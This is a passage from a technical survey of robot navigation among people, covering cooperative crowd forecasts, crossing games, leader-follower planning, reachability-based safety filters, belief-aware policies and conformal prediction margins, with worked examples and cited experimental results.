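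Uncertainty looks like the obvious cause. The region where each person might be grows with time, and in a crowd these regions soon cover the floor. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that the problem would remain even without uncertainty:

1. The planner gives each robot path a cost, made up of its length and penalties for colliding with people. It chooses the path with the lowest expected cost.
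2. Suppose that the planner knows exactly where everyone will be at every moment. The robot then has to fit its path into the space that those movements leave free.
3. Each additional person takes up some of that space, while the floor stays the same size. The cost of the best path therefore rises as the crowd grows.
4. Uncertainty spreads each person's possible positions over more of the floor, so it can only raise the cost further.

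Better forecasts of this kind therefore help only up to a certain crowd density. Two people are enough to cause the problem if they walk shoulder to shoulder, as in one of Trautman's examples. Suppose they come towards the robot in an aisle 2.4 m wide, with their centres 0.8 m apart and each 0.8 m from the nearest wall. The robot and both people are discs 0.6 m across. The robot needs 1.2 m between their centres to pass between them, or 0.9 m between a centre and the wall to pass outside them, so it cannot get through. If each person moves 0.3 m towards the nearest wall, the gap between their centres grows to 1.4 m and the robot fits with 10 cm to spare on each side.

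One objection is that the forecast in the second step is perfect only for people who don't react to the robot, since it keeps their movements the same whichever path the robot takes. A perfect forecast for the aisle would show the two people moving apart as the robot approached. The argument therefore shows only that a planner can miss a usable path when its forecasts don't account for the robot's plan, not that prediction is useless in dense crowds.

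### Counting on people to make room

The simplest fix is a conditioned forecast in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses. In the thesis, Trautman rejects this because it assumes the robot can fully control the crowd, which would make the robot "overaggressive" and potentially dangerous, and recommends a joint forecast instead.

The method starts with a separate forecast for each agent, including the robot, and multiplies their probabilities together. It then multiplies the result by a factor for each pair of agents,

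1 − α exp(−d²/2h²),

where d is the distance between them and h sets how far the effect reaches. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two agents are in the same place and close to 1 when they are far apart. Combinations of paths that bring agents very close together therefore become improbable, and those in which several agents each move aside a little become relatively more likely. The controller searches for the most probable combination, and the robot follows its own part of it. If a person does not make room, the observations should eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation and send the robot around them, provided that it still has space to turn.

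Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. According to conference slides by Trautman and Patel, the planner without a model of cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the planner with one. In one run, a robot that did not expect people to cooperate hit a wall while trying to get out of their way. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) developed a faster version of the joint forecast.

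The comparison favours the cooperative planner too much, because the planner without the model was tested in denser crowds. The slides sort the runs by density, and 58 of that planner's runs fell in the four densest bands, compared with 21 of the cooperative planner's. With the same mix of crowds and its own failure rate in each band, the cooperative planner would have failed in about 32% of runs. Modelling cooperation therefore seems to have halved the rate of unsafe runs, not cut it by two thirds. The cooperative planner failed in all five of its runs in the two densest bands, so there is also a limit to the crowd density it can handle.

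Joint forecasts take a lot of computation. If each person can move in eight directions at each step, five people have 8²⁰ (about a billion billion) possible combinations of movements over four steps. Trautman and Patel's faster version searches only near each agent's likely paths and replans in about 0.2 s, but it may miss the best combination.

Simulation can make such planners look safer than they are. Trautman and Patel found that one variant of their method had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs among recorded pedestrians. They attribute the difference to simulated people yielding too readily. Recorded pedestrians cannot yield to the robot at all, so tests with them may make a planner look less safe than it is. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) adds that many demonstrations in dense crowds neither report controlled simulator densities nor test at densities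 beyond those used in training, so it is unclear whether their success would carry over.

### A crossing game

Suppose a robot and a person reach a crossing together, and each must go or wait without knowing what the other will choose. If both go, they collide and each receives a penalty of 100. If only one goes, that one receives no penalty and the one who waits receives a penalty of 1. If both wait, each receives a penalty of 2. Each cell lists the robot's penalty first.

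| | Person goes | Person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | 100, 100 | 0, 1 |
| Robot waits | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent can lower its cost by changing its choice alone. The robot does better to go if the person waits (a cost of 0 instead of 2) and to wait if the person goes (a cost of 1 instead of 100). The same holds for the person, so the game has two equilibria in which one agent goes and the other waits.

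It also has a third, *mixed* equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Let q be the probability that the other agent goes. Going then costs 100q on average, and waiting costs q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q. An agent is willing to choose at random only if the two costs are equal, so

100q = 2 − q, and q = 2/101.

Each agent goes about 2% of the time. Both wait with probability (99/101)², or about 96%, and they collide about once in 2,550 encounters. The average cost to each is 1.98, almost twice the cost of always yielding to an agent that always goes. If they kept repeating the game with these probabilities, it would take about 25 rounds on average for at least one of them to go. This resembles the deadlock between robots described earlier, although here each agent's strategy is a best response to the other's.

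### What the other agent expects

A robot that knows the person's destination, walking speed and every value in the table still can't tell who will go first, because the table is the same for both agents. It also needs to know which equilibrium the person expects. If each expects the other to yield, both go, and if each expects the other to go, both wait. In either case, neither has misjudged the other's goal and each has made the best choice given what they expect, so more measurements of where the person is heading would not prevent the mistake.

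Game theorists call the problem of settling on one of several equilibria *equilibrium selection*. A difference that both agents can see often solves it. In Vassallo and colleagues' first experiment, no walker who was on course to pass second went first, which suggests that people let the agent that is ahead go first. In the running example, both would reach the crossing after 4 s, so neither is ahead. The robot could create a difference by slowing down early enough, and by enough, for the person to notice.

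*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compares a robot that signalled its destination with one that signalled the side on which it would pass. Forty-five participants repeatedly walked the length of a hallway to put stickers on pads at each end, while a robot drove the other way. Knowing the robot's destination helps little in such a meeting, because the two agents mainly need to settle which side each will take.

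The robot chose its motion using a model of what an observer would infer. The model gives each possible intention g a probability proportional to exp(−C(g)/λ), where C(g) is the cost of the motion seen so far if g is the robot's intention, and λ is larger for less attentive observers. If the cost is 1 for an intention to pass on the left and 2 for the right, an attentive observer with λ = 0.5 gives the left a probability of 0.88. A distracted observer with λ = 5 gives it only 0.55, and so learns little from the same motion.

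People walked more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on, especially when it updated its choice of side as they moved. They also rated this robot more competent and less demanding. In a second study with 45 people, motion that signalled intent still helped distracted participants walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this benefit. These results fit the crossing game, in which knowing the other agent's goal is less useful than knowing which outcome it expects.

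### Planning to influence the other agent

A *leader-follower* model, or Stackelberg game, removes the ambiguity by assuming that one agent commits first and the other responds. If the robot leads in the crossing game, it predicts that the person will wait when it goes, because the person's penalty would be 1 for waiting and 100 for going. The robot's own penalty is then 0 if it goes and 1 if it waits, since the person goes when the robot waits. The robot therefore always goes first, and this outcome follows from the assumption that it leads.

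Trautman and Patel cite work by Sadigh and colleagues (2018) that plans a robot car's actions by using their effects on human drivers. Suppose the robot car, at 10 m/s, could pull into a lane 15 m in front of a driver doing 15 m/s. If the planner forecasts that the driver will keep a constant speed, it predicts contact after 3 s and rejects the move. In a leader-follower forecast, the driver brakes at 2 m/s² and closes the gap by only 6.25 m before the speeds match, so the move looks acceptable. But if the driver takes 1 s to react, the gap shrinks by another 5 m, leaving 3.75 m. If the driver takes 2 s, the cars collide, so the robot's move creates a danger that only the driver's prompt reaction can remove.

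A planner that predicts how people will react to the robot can take advantage of them even without causing a collision. Knödler (2025), in *Safe and Interaction-Aware Local Motion Planning in Human-Centered Environments*, built such a planner around the social force model, in which goals attract pedestrians while obstacles and other agents repel them. The predicted motion of the pedestrians depends on the robot's planned actions, so the planner can choose actions that guide them. Knödler warns that the designer needs expert knowledge to write a cost function that does not exploit pedestrians' cooperation.

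In the crossing game, suppose the leading robot adds w times the person's cost to its own. Going first then has a cost of w, and waiting has a cost of 1. With any weight below 1, the robot makes the person wait every time. With a weight of 1, the two options have equal cost, so the designer still needs a rule for who goes first, such as giving priority to the agent with less room to stop.

A forecast conditioned on the robot's plan also stops being valid if the robot does something else. *CARE* (2026), which concerns robots that carry loads under human guidance, argues that the predicted response must stay tied to the command the robot actually executes. A safety filter can break this link. If the planner predicts that a person will pass behind the robot as it accelerates, and the filter then makes the robot brake, the planner has no forecast of what the person will do next. The planner should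 therefore also predict how the person will respond to the filter's fallback.

### Overestimating willingness to yield

In the crossing game, let y be the robot's estimate of the probability that the person will yield. The robot's expected loss is 100(1 − y) if it goes and 1 + y if it waits, so it goes only when y is above 99/101, or about 98%. Suppose the true probability is 95%. The expected loss is then 5 for going and 1.95 for waiting, so the robot should wait. But if its estimate is 99%, it calculates an expected loss of 1 for going and 1.99 for waiting, so it goes. It will collide in one encounter in twenty because its estimate is four percentage points too high.

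A forecast learned from recordings can easily contain such an error. For example, in half of 100 recorded crossings of two walkers, A and B, B might glance up and begin to hang back, so A goes. In the other half, B clearly means to go, so A waits. A model with no data on B's glance will learn that B yields whenever A goes, and a robot using that model in A's place will plan as if going makes B yield. But A went because B was already yielding. A robot that always goes would also go in the half of the encounters in which B did not mean to yield.

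People may also respond differently to a robot than to another person. Lo, Fernandez and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces* that models learned from human crowds poorly represent how people respond to robots. A model's high score on recordings of people therefore doesn't show that it can predict how often people will yield to a robot.

### Solving for both agents at once

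Lo and colleagues also object to models in which the other agents already know what the robot is doing. Such models describe agents taking turns, but people and robots in a shared space act at the same time. In a *simultaneous game*, neither agent moves first. The controller assigns each agent a cost function and searches for an equilibrium, often by repeatedly improving the plans until neither agent can do better by changing only its own plan.

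The equilibrium this kind of search finds depends on its starting guess. The person does not know that guess and may expect a different equilibrium. In the crossing game, suppose the search starts with the robot going. The person's best response is to wait, the robot's best response to that is to go, and the search stops. If the search starts with the robot waiting, it stops at the other equilibrium, in which the person goes and the robot waits.

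Lo and colleagues' planner uses its ordinary forecast for most of the encounter. At the point where a collision could occur, and a mistake would be most serious, it assumes the worst change in the pedestrian's speed that it allows for and rejects any action that could then lead to a collision. In tests with several types of pedestrian modelled from a field study, the planner had no collisions and avoided 55% of the unexpected stops made by a planner that assumed reciprocal behaviour.

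The theory-of-mind method in *AToM* (2025) uses a simultaneous game differently. *Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others think and intend. The method assumes that the person carries a mental version of the game, including expectations about the robot that may be wrong. Each agent in this imagined game wants to reach its goal with little effort and without coming too close to others or to obstacles. The controller repeats four steps:

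1. It solves the imagined game, which gives a forecast of the person's path and an estimate of the path that the person expects from the robot.
2. It gives the first of these to a separate planner, which chooses the robot's actual motion.
3. It observes what both agents do.
4. It adjusts the top speed and preferred distance that it thinks the person attributes to each agent, so that the next forecasts fit better.

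The separation avoids an endless loop in which the robot's plan and the forecast depend on each other. It also lets the controller represent a person who misjudges the robot. But the adjusted quantities are only speeds and distances, which don't directly represent who the person expects to yield.

In the test with people, ten participants each walked through a doorway 20 times while a robot also needed to use it. All 200 rounds finished without a collision. One participant always went first after the fifth round. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 and gave way after round 15. The robot became quicker when a participant behaved consistently, as one would expect if the method were learning. However, the paper reports no comparison with another method in this test, so people's own adaptation could explain part of the improvement. The paper compares the method with a social force model in simulation,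 where that model led to collisions in 7 of 15 rounds.

### Conditioned forecasts among real people

*Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of forecast in an earlier experiment. A robot crossed a room in which five people were walking to assigned places, and the people did not know where the robot was going. The controller considered 17 candidate motions and used the Trajectron++ network to generate 30 possible futures, looking 4.8 s ahead. In the conditioned version, it generated new futures for each candidate motion, so that the people's predicted movements could depend on that motion.

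The researchers tested each kind of forecast with two controllers, one that considered only the average cost and one that also penalised variation in the cost. With unconditioned forecasts, the first controller was unsafe and the second was too conservative. With conditioned forecasts, neither had a collision, and the second performed best overall. These results fit the freezing robot argument. But each combination had only five runs, and the ten collision-free runs with conditioned forecasts are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%.

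The larger study by Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, is much less encouraging about cooperation. Eighty people took part, in pairs, at sites in Michigan and Toulouse. They built towers from coloured blocks at tables around a small workspace while a robot drove between the tables and repeatedly crossed their paths. Each pair completed five trials, lasting about three and a half minutes on average, with the same planner but a different way of predicting people:

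- no prediction, with the robot unable to perceive the people at all;
- people stand still;
- people keep a constant velocity;
- a neural network predicts the joint motion of the people and the robot;
- a planner called CoHAN optimises the paths of the people and the robot together, assuming that they cooperate.

The models that assumed cooperation did not improve on the simpler ones. People often did not cooperate with the robot in return, which hurt its performance. When the robot moved more efficiently, this often made people less efficient and less comfortable.

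The study also found that the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, did not reliably indicate how well the robot would navigate. In the aisle, a forecast with a small average error can still be wrong about who goes first. Placing the person half a metre too far along their path produces the same error as placing them half a metre too far back, but the first mistake may lead the robot to go behind the person and the second to cut in front.

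These results are compatible with Trautman's finding that people make room in a dining hall. Stratton and colleagues' participants had towers to finish in a cramped space and had instructions not to talk, so moving aside may have been harder or less worthwhile. Warehouses and factories are more like that workspace than like a dining hall. A robot there can use a conditioned forecast to find gaps that a single forecast would hide, but it should enter a gap only if it will have enough room to stop if the person does not respond as predicted.

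## Choosing an action while several intentions remain possible

A robot that keeps enough room to stop can postpone deciding what the person intends, but it still needs a rule for driving in the meantime. Suppose the robot in the aisle has measured the person's speed at 0.8 m/s and, as calculated earlier, assigns probability 0.18 to "keep going" and 0.82 to "give way". A *likeliest-type* policy plans for "give way" alone. A *contingency* policy discards only the types whose probability is below a threshold and stays safe against the rest. A *robust* policy stays safe against every type on the list, however improbable. A *learning-aware* policy also discards improbable types, but its safety calculation includes how the belief will change as the person moves, so it prepares for a discarded type to become plausible again. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared all four.

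With a threshold of 0.2, the contingency policy discards "keep going", which has a probability of 0.18, and prepares for the same person as the likeliest-type policy. If the belief is accurate, 18 of every 100 people who look like this one intend to go first, and neither plan allows for them. The cut-off also means that a small change in measured speed can change the plan. A reading of 0.81 m/s instead of 0.80 would have put "keep going" at 0.21, and the robot would have had to guard against it.

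### Plans that branch later

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "contingency planning" more widely in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, for plans shaped like a tree. The trunk is a first stretch that the robot drives whatever the other agent intends, and it splits into one branch for each intention that is still possible. The planner must choose the same actions for every branch until the robot will be able to tell the branches apart. Without that rule, the planner could pick a different first action for each intention, and the robot would not yet know which one to take.

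The robot in the aisle can plan this way by holding 1.5 m/s until the braking deadline at 2.9 s. If it has determined by then that the person is giving way, it drives on and reaches the crossing after 4 s. Otherwise it brakes, lets the person pass and sets off again at once, reaching the crossing after about 5 s. If it instead slows immediately to let the person pass first, it reaches the crossing after 4.7 s.

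If the robot can count on learning the person's intention in time, the branching plan takes 4 s with probability 0.82 and 5 s with probability 0.18, an average of about 4.2 s. It beats slowing down immediately unless the probability of "keep going" is above 0.7. The probabilities decide only which plan is quicker, because the braking branch protects a person who keeps going whatever probability the robot assigns to that. Zheng and colleagues likewise allow probabilities to weight the costs of the branches but keep a branch for every unresolved intention, however low its probability. As an illustration, they suggest treating an intention as settled once its probability exceeds 0.95. With two types, any alternative with a probability of 0.05 or more then keeps its branch, so "keep going" at 0.18 would stay in the plan.

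Such a plan can still fail if the planner expects the branches to separate before the braking deadline but the robot recognises the intention only after that deadline. Zheng and colleagues note that fixing the branching time in advance can also make the vehicle overcautious. The tree also grows quickly with the number of people, since five people with three possible intentions each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

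A plan also covers only a limited time, so a branch can satisfy every constraint and still end with the robot moving at full speed a metre from the person. Planners can prevent this by requiring each branch to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as being stopped clear of the person's path. Applying this rule requires a way to identify such states.

### The worst-case recursion

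*Reachability analysis* computes the states from which the robot can stay safe whatever the other agent does within its limits. It starts from a safety margin g(x), which is negative if the state x is already a failure. For the robot in the aisle, g could be the distance between the centres minus 0.6 m. The analysis then finds a value V(x), the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot always makes its best choice and the other agent always makes the worst one for the robot. This value satisfies

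V(x) = min{ g(x), maxₐ minₒ V(f(x, a, o)) }.

Here a is the robot's next action, o is the other agent's, and f(x, a, o) is the state to which they lead. Each part has a plain meaning:

- V(f(x, a, o)) is the smallest margin from the next state onwards.
- The minimum over o picks the other agent's most harmful action.
- The maximum over a picks the robot's best action, given that harmful reply.
- The outer minimum compares the result with the present margin, so a later recovery cannot cancel out a collision now.

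In the formula, the other agent chooses its action in response to the robot's, which gives it a slight advantage over a real person, who has to act at the same time as the robot. The states where V is zero or more form the *safe set*.

A computer finds V by starting with V = g and applying the formula repeatedly until V stops changing. In a simple example, a robot and a person face each other along a row of tiles, with n free tiles between them. In each step, the person can advance one tile or stand still. The robot can drive forward one tile or brake, in which case it rolls one more tile and then stops permanently. As in passive safety, only contact with a moving robot counts as a failure.

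At the start V = n, so even zero free tiles looks safe. The first update covers one step, in which the robot rolls one tile whatever it chooses and the person may take another, so V falls to n − 2. In the next update, braking still gives n − 2 but driving on gives n − 4. The robot therefore brakes and V stays at n − 2, so the computation is finished and the robot needs two free tiles. For a real robot with a person straight ahead, the same reasoning gives the separation of 3.57 m found earlier.

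A robot that never moves does well under this formula, so Hu and colleagues add a target. Let ℓ(x) be zero or more when the robot is in the region it wants to reach. Then

V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), maxₐ minₒ V(f(x, a, o)) } }.

A value of zero or more now means that the robot can reach the target without failing on the way. The full version also assumes that bounded random disturbances take their worst values.

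Given V, a designer can build a safety filter that lets the planner act freely while V is positive and takes over with the maximising action when V reaches zero. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a filter intervenes abruptly because it waits until the last possible moment. The paper instead uses a learned value function as a control barrier function. In a racing simulator study with 83 participants, drivers found this smoother filter more comfortable than the last-moment one, and it was at least as robust.

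The main practical obstacle is the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables need ten billion points and eighteen need 10³⁶. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used grid methods in practice on systems with at most six variables. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the guarantee does not apply to the approximation.

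### Adding the belief to the state

The robust policy applies this recursion with every type's actions allowed at every future moment. It therefore plans as if the robot will never learn anything more about the person, however long it watches. To remove that assumption, Hu and colleagues enlarge the state to z = (x, b), where b is the belief. A new function F moves both parts forward: physics moves the agents, and the estimator updates the belief from what the other agent does. The recursion becomes

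V(z) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), maxₐ minₒ V(F(z, a, o)) } },

where o must now come from a set O(z). This set contains every action that is open to at least one type whose probability is at or above the threshold.

The restriction on o is the *inference hypothesis*, which requires the other agent's next action to fit some type that the robot still considers plausible. This is an assumption about the estimator, not a physical limit, since a person whom the robot expects to give way can still keep going. By the time a person does something that only a "keep going" type would do, the estimator must already have raised that type above the threshold. Hu and colleagues prove that if the hypothesis holds at every step and the robot starts where V(z) is zero or more, the robot can reach its target safely. With a threshold of zero, the robot never discards a type and the policy becomes the robust one.

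The enlarged state helps less when the belief can change quickly. In the aisle example, each type's speed range extends two standard deviations either side of its mean, from 0.2 to 1.0 m/s for "give way" and from 0.8 to 1.6 m/s for "keep going". If the belief in "keep going" is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.2, that type is discarded and the person is assumed to walk at no more than 1.0 m/s. But one reading of 1.0 m/s brings the belief back to 0.5, and from then on the person may walk at up to 1.6 m/s. If the robot takes ten readings a second and needs 1.2 s to stop, the contingency policy allows for the person to cover 1.20 m in that time, the learning-aware policy 1.86 m and the robust policy 1.92 m. The learning-aware policy is almost as cautious as the robust one here because a single reading can restore the discarded type.

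Now suppose the robot has taken ten readings of 0.8 m/s and treated them as independent, the mistake described earlier. The probability of "keep going" is then about three in ten million, and it takes ten readings of 1.0 m/s to restore it. The learning-aware policy now leaves room for the person to cover only 1.32 m, so the robot can drive faster even though nothing about the person has changed. An overconfident estimator enlarges the calculated safe set while making the inference hypothesis less likely to be true.

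Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by testing the estimator on a large dataset. The hypothesis can fail even in simulation. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026), it failed in 475 of 20,000 trials, 338 of which ended unsafely.

### Ambiguous motion and how to end it

In Hu and colleagues' driving example, a car approaches someone crossing a highway on foot or on a Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter. On their map, a pedestrian can move up or down across the road at up to 2 m/s, while a Segway rider can move only down, but at up to 8 m/s.

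The minimisation in the recursion selects the other agent's action that is worst for the car, and that agent's actions now affect the car's belief as well as its surroundings. Both types can move down at 2 m/s, which is halfway between the midpoints of their ranges, 0 m/s for the pedestrian and 4 m/s down for the rider. If both types have the same spread, moving at this speed leaves the belief unchanged, as a steady 0.9 m/s does in the aisle. The car must then leave room both for a pedestrian who turns back and for a rider who moves forward at 8 m/s. An opponent who wants a collision gains by staying ambiguous, because if it revealed its type, the car would have to allow for only one of these movements.

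The maximisation gives the car the opposite incentive. In one simulated run, the opponent alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements for the first 4.4 s. The car then turned left. To stay in the car's way, the opponent had to move up, which a Segway rider in this model cannot do. This revealed that the opponent was a pedestrian, who could move back down at no more than 2 m/s, so the car turned right and passed safely in front.

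The car gathers information only when knowing the other agent's type would make the car's future safer or let it reach its target, because the recursion has no separate reward for knowledge. It also has no penalty for alarming people, so a designer who wants to avoid probing manoeuvres near pedestrians has to add one. Few pedestrians try to deceive a car, but someone who hesitates at the kerb can unintentionally produce the same ambiguous motion as someone who does.

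### The five-dimensional test

Hu and colleagues simplified this example to five state variables so that they could solve the recursion on a grid. Three variables described the car, one described the person, who could move only along a line, and one described the belief. They computed all four policies at the same grid resolution and tested each in 1,000 simulated encounters with random starting states, starting beliefs and hidden types. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

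The learning-aware policy used a threshold of 0.2. In one condition, the person's actions satisfied the inference hypothesis at that threshold. In the other, the person could also violate the hypothesis by taking actions that fitted only types with probabilities as low as 0.05.

| Policy | Failures, hypothesis true | Mean time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
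| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Learning-aware | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

While the hypothesis held, the learning-aware policy was as safe as the robust one and took about a quarter less time. It was also safer and faster than the contingency policy, although both discard improbable types. The contingency policy does not account for the possibility that a discarded type may return, so it can drive into a position where it cannot handle that type. It also does not account for the possibility that it may soon rule out some of the remaining types, so it leaves room for all of them throughout its plan.

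When the person's behavior violated the hypothesis, the learning-aware policy lost nearly all of its safety advantage over the contingency policy, failing 33 times compared with 37. That difference could easily be chance. The robust policy, which doesn't rely on the hypothesis, still had no failures. A designer who cannot defend the hypothesis for the people at a site must therefore accept about 1.5 s of extra time per encounter to get the robust policy's protection.

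### Larger tests

The full version of the example has 18 variables. The person has nine possible goals as well as two classes, and both agents can move in two dimensions. That is too many variables to handle on a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, with the car and an adversary learning against each other. They tested each policy 1,000 times against each of four simulated people. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that did not finish within 10 s, including those that failed.

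| Simulated person | Likeliest type | Contingency | Robust | Learning-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, respects the hypothesis | 40.7 / 40.7 | 31.2 / 39.5 | 22.3 / 84.6 | 5.7 / 5.9 |
| Deceptive, free to break it | 62.5 / 62.5 | 51.3 / 53.6 | 8.1 / 84.4 | 36.4 / 36.4 |
| Hostile, but ignores the car's belief | 5.2 / 5.2 | 1.5 / 2.3 | 7.4 / 81.2 | 1.0 / 1.5 |
| Walks to a goal with random errors | 10.3 / 10.3 | 6.0 / 14.5 | 5.2 / 54.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 |

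The failure rates are no longer zero because the trained networks only approximate the policies that the theorem covers. Even the robust policy failed in 22.3% of runs against the restricted deceiver, a higher rate than against the free one. An exact robust policy starting from safe states would not have failed against either.

The learning-aware policy's failure rate ranged from 0.5% to 36.4%, depending on the kind of person it encountered. It was clearly the best policy on both measures with the person who walks to a goal with random errors, who is the closest of the four to an ordinary pedestrian. Against a deceiver who could break the hypothesis, it failed more than four times as often as the robust policy. But the robust policy completed fewer than one in six of those runs, so much of its lower failure rate may come from making little progress.

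Hu and colleagues tested a bad starting belief in a single run. They gave the car a probability of 0.92 that the person would not cross and 0.01 for each of the other eight goals, and set the threshold at 0.05. The person crossed anyway and later reversed abruptly. The likeliest-type policy collided after 6.2 s. The contingency policy, which had discarded every crossing goal before the encounter began, collided after 6.7 s. The robust policy stopped and ran out of time. The learning-aware policy restored the discarded goals as evidence came in and got past safely, even though the person's reversal violated the hypothesis.

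Their largest test used an intersection from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. A neural network called the Motion Transformer produced 64 possible futures for an oncoming car, and these futures served as the belief, which brought the state to 200 variables. The adversary learned that small deviations could greatly change the network's forecasts, and used them to intercept the robot car. The robot car collided when its planner simply replanned with each new forecast. With the learning-aware policy, it slowed before the adversary turned and passed safely. It also passed safely with the robust policy, but made harsher evasive moves. The study covers only this intersection, so it shows that the method can run at this scale but not how often it would fail in traffic.

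### One limit for each intention

A cheaper method leaves the belief out of the state and gives the robot a separate safety limit for each intention at every moment. Pandya, Wei and Liu (2023), in *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction*, start from a safety index φ, which is at most zero in safe states, and limit how fast it may rise. This is the control-barrier idea with the sign reversed. The rate depends partly on how the person moves, so each intention i sets its own limit on the robot's action u:

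L·u ≤ Sᵢ − kᵢγᵢ.

L describes how the robot's action affects φ. Sᵢ is the room for action the robot would have if a person with intention i moved exactly as predicted. γᵢ is the room it loses if the person departs from the prediction by one standard deviation in the worst direction, and kᵢ is the number of standard deviations the robot allows for. L is the same for every intention, so the limits are parallel and the robot only has to obey the strictest one.

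The designer chooses an acceptable probability ε that the person will move outside the margins. The kᵢ must then satisfy

Σ P(i) C(kᵢ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where P(i) is the belief in intention i and C(k) is the probability that the person's motion stays within k standard deviations of the prediction.

For the person in the aisle, take ε = 0.03. If the robot guards only against "give way", the sum cannot exceed 0.82, however large the margin. If it uses the same k for both types, it needs k = 2.17, which means allowing for a "keep going" person at up to 1.63 m/s. Pandya and colleagues also let the margins differ, choosing them so that the limits come as close together as possible. With about 1.4 standard deviations for "keep going" and 4.4 for "give way", both types reach their limit at 1.48 m/s and the sum is still at least 0.97. (Their procedure also discourages large values of k, so it would not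 go quite this far.)

The robot gains room by shrinking the margin for the less likely intention. A person who intends to keep going now moves outside the margin 16% of the time instead of 3%. The total probability of moving outside the margin stays within 3% only if 0.18 is the right probability for "keep going", so this method depends more on an accurate belief than equal margins do.

In 25-second simulations, Pandya and colleagues made a robot chase a person who had three possible goals, so that dangerous moments were common. The robot was meant to stay at least 1 m away 97% of the time. It kept that distance 90.9% of the time when it guarded only against the most likely goal, 98.1% with equal safety margins for all three goals, and 97.3% with unequal margins. Unequal margins left the robot a 26% larger set of permitted actions than equal ones. In one failure of the controller that guarded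 only against the most likely goal, the person had turned towards a new goal while the robot still considered the old one more likely, and the robot reached a state where it could no longer keep its distance.

These percentages count time steps, not encounters, so a robot scoring 97.3% still spent about 0.7 s per run inside the 1 m limit. When the robot was driving to set destinations instead of chasing the person, all three controllers kept it outside this limit at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 95% for a robot with no safety controller. A test made up mostly of uneventful driving would have shown little difference between the three controllers.

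### When positions are uncertain too

So far, we have assumed that the robot knows where the person is and is uncertain only about what the person will do. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, enlarge the state in a similar way to handle noisy position estimates. Instead of a belief about types, their state contains the estimated position and its covariance, which describes how far the estimate is likely to be wrong.

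Each new measurement shifts the estimate by an unpredictable amount. Paudel and Borquez let an adversary choose the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, up to κ standard deviations. They also enlarge the collision region by κ times the largest standard deviation of the position. If the aisle robot's estimate of the person's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and κ is 3, the discs count as touching when their centres are 0.9 m apart instead of 0.6 m.

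In one simulation, a car steered past an obstacle while driving away from a beacon, so its position measurements became noisier. With an ordinary reachability filter that treated the position estimate as exact, the car collided in 61.3% of 2,000 runs. There were no collisions with the new filter or with an ordinary filter whose fixed margin was large enough for the worst uncertainty, but the fixed-margin filter intervened 49% of the time, compared with 29% for the new filter.

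The method was more intrusive in a pursuit test with deliberately heavy noise. It intervened in at least 91% of runs, and its unsafe region was on average at least 13 times as large as the ordinary one. It reduced collisions from 24–30% of runs to 0.1–2.5%, depending on the initial uncertainty.

The accompanying theorem applies to one instant at a time. With κ = 3 and a correct covariance, the true position is outside the collision region with at least 98.9% probability. If errors were independent, a failure chance of up to 1.1% at each of 40 moments could produce a 36% chance of at least one failure. Real position errors persist from one moment to the next, which should lower that figure, but the theorem gives no bound for a whole encounter.

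## Putting a probability on failure

*Conformal prediction* can use prediction errors from recorded encounters to set a safety margin that holds for a whole encounter with a chosen probability. It works with any forecast, from constant velocity to a neural network, and requires no assumptions about how the errors are distributed. The guarantee does require the recorded encounters to resemble future ones.

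### From recorded errors to a margin

Suppose the robot in the aisle predicts that people will keep a constant velocity, and its designer accepts that a person may stray outside the margin in 10% of encounters. The calculation has four steps.

1. Record 99 encounters. For each one, note the largest distance between the person's predicted and actual positions at any moment. This is the encounter's *score*.
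2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate (N + 1)(1 − α) and round up, where N is the number of encounters and α the permitted failure rate. Here 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest score.
4. Add the margin to the distance that the robot keeps from the predicted position.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.5 m, the robot must keep its centre 1.1 m from the person's predicted centre. If the person stays within 0.5 m of the prediction, their centres are at least 0.6 m apart, so the discs do not overlap. With this margin, the robot has to slow to 1.12 m/s instead of 1.28 m/s to let the person pass first, and it reaches the crossing after 5.3 s instead of 4.7 s.

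The 90th score is the right one because, if all 100 encounters come from the same source, the new encounter's score has a 10% chance of exceeding it. When the new score is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and it exceeds the 90th smallest old score only if it takes one of the top ten. Each score is the worst error of an entire encounter, so the 10% also applies to an entire encounter.

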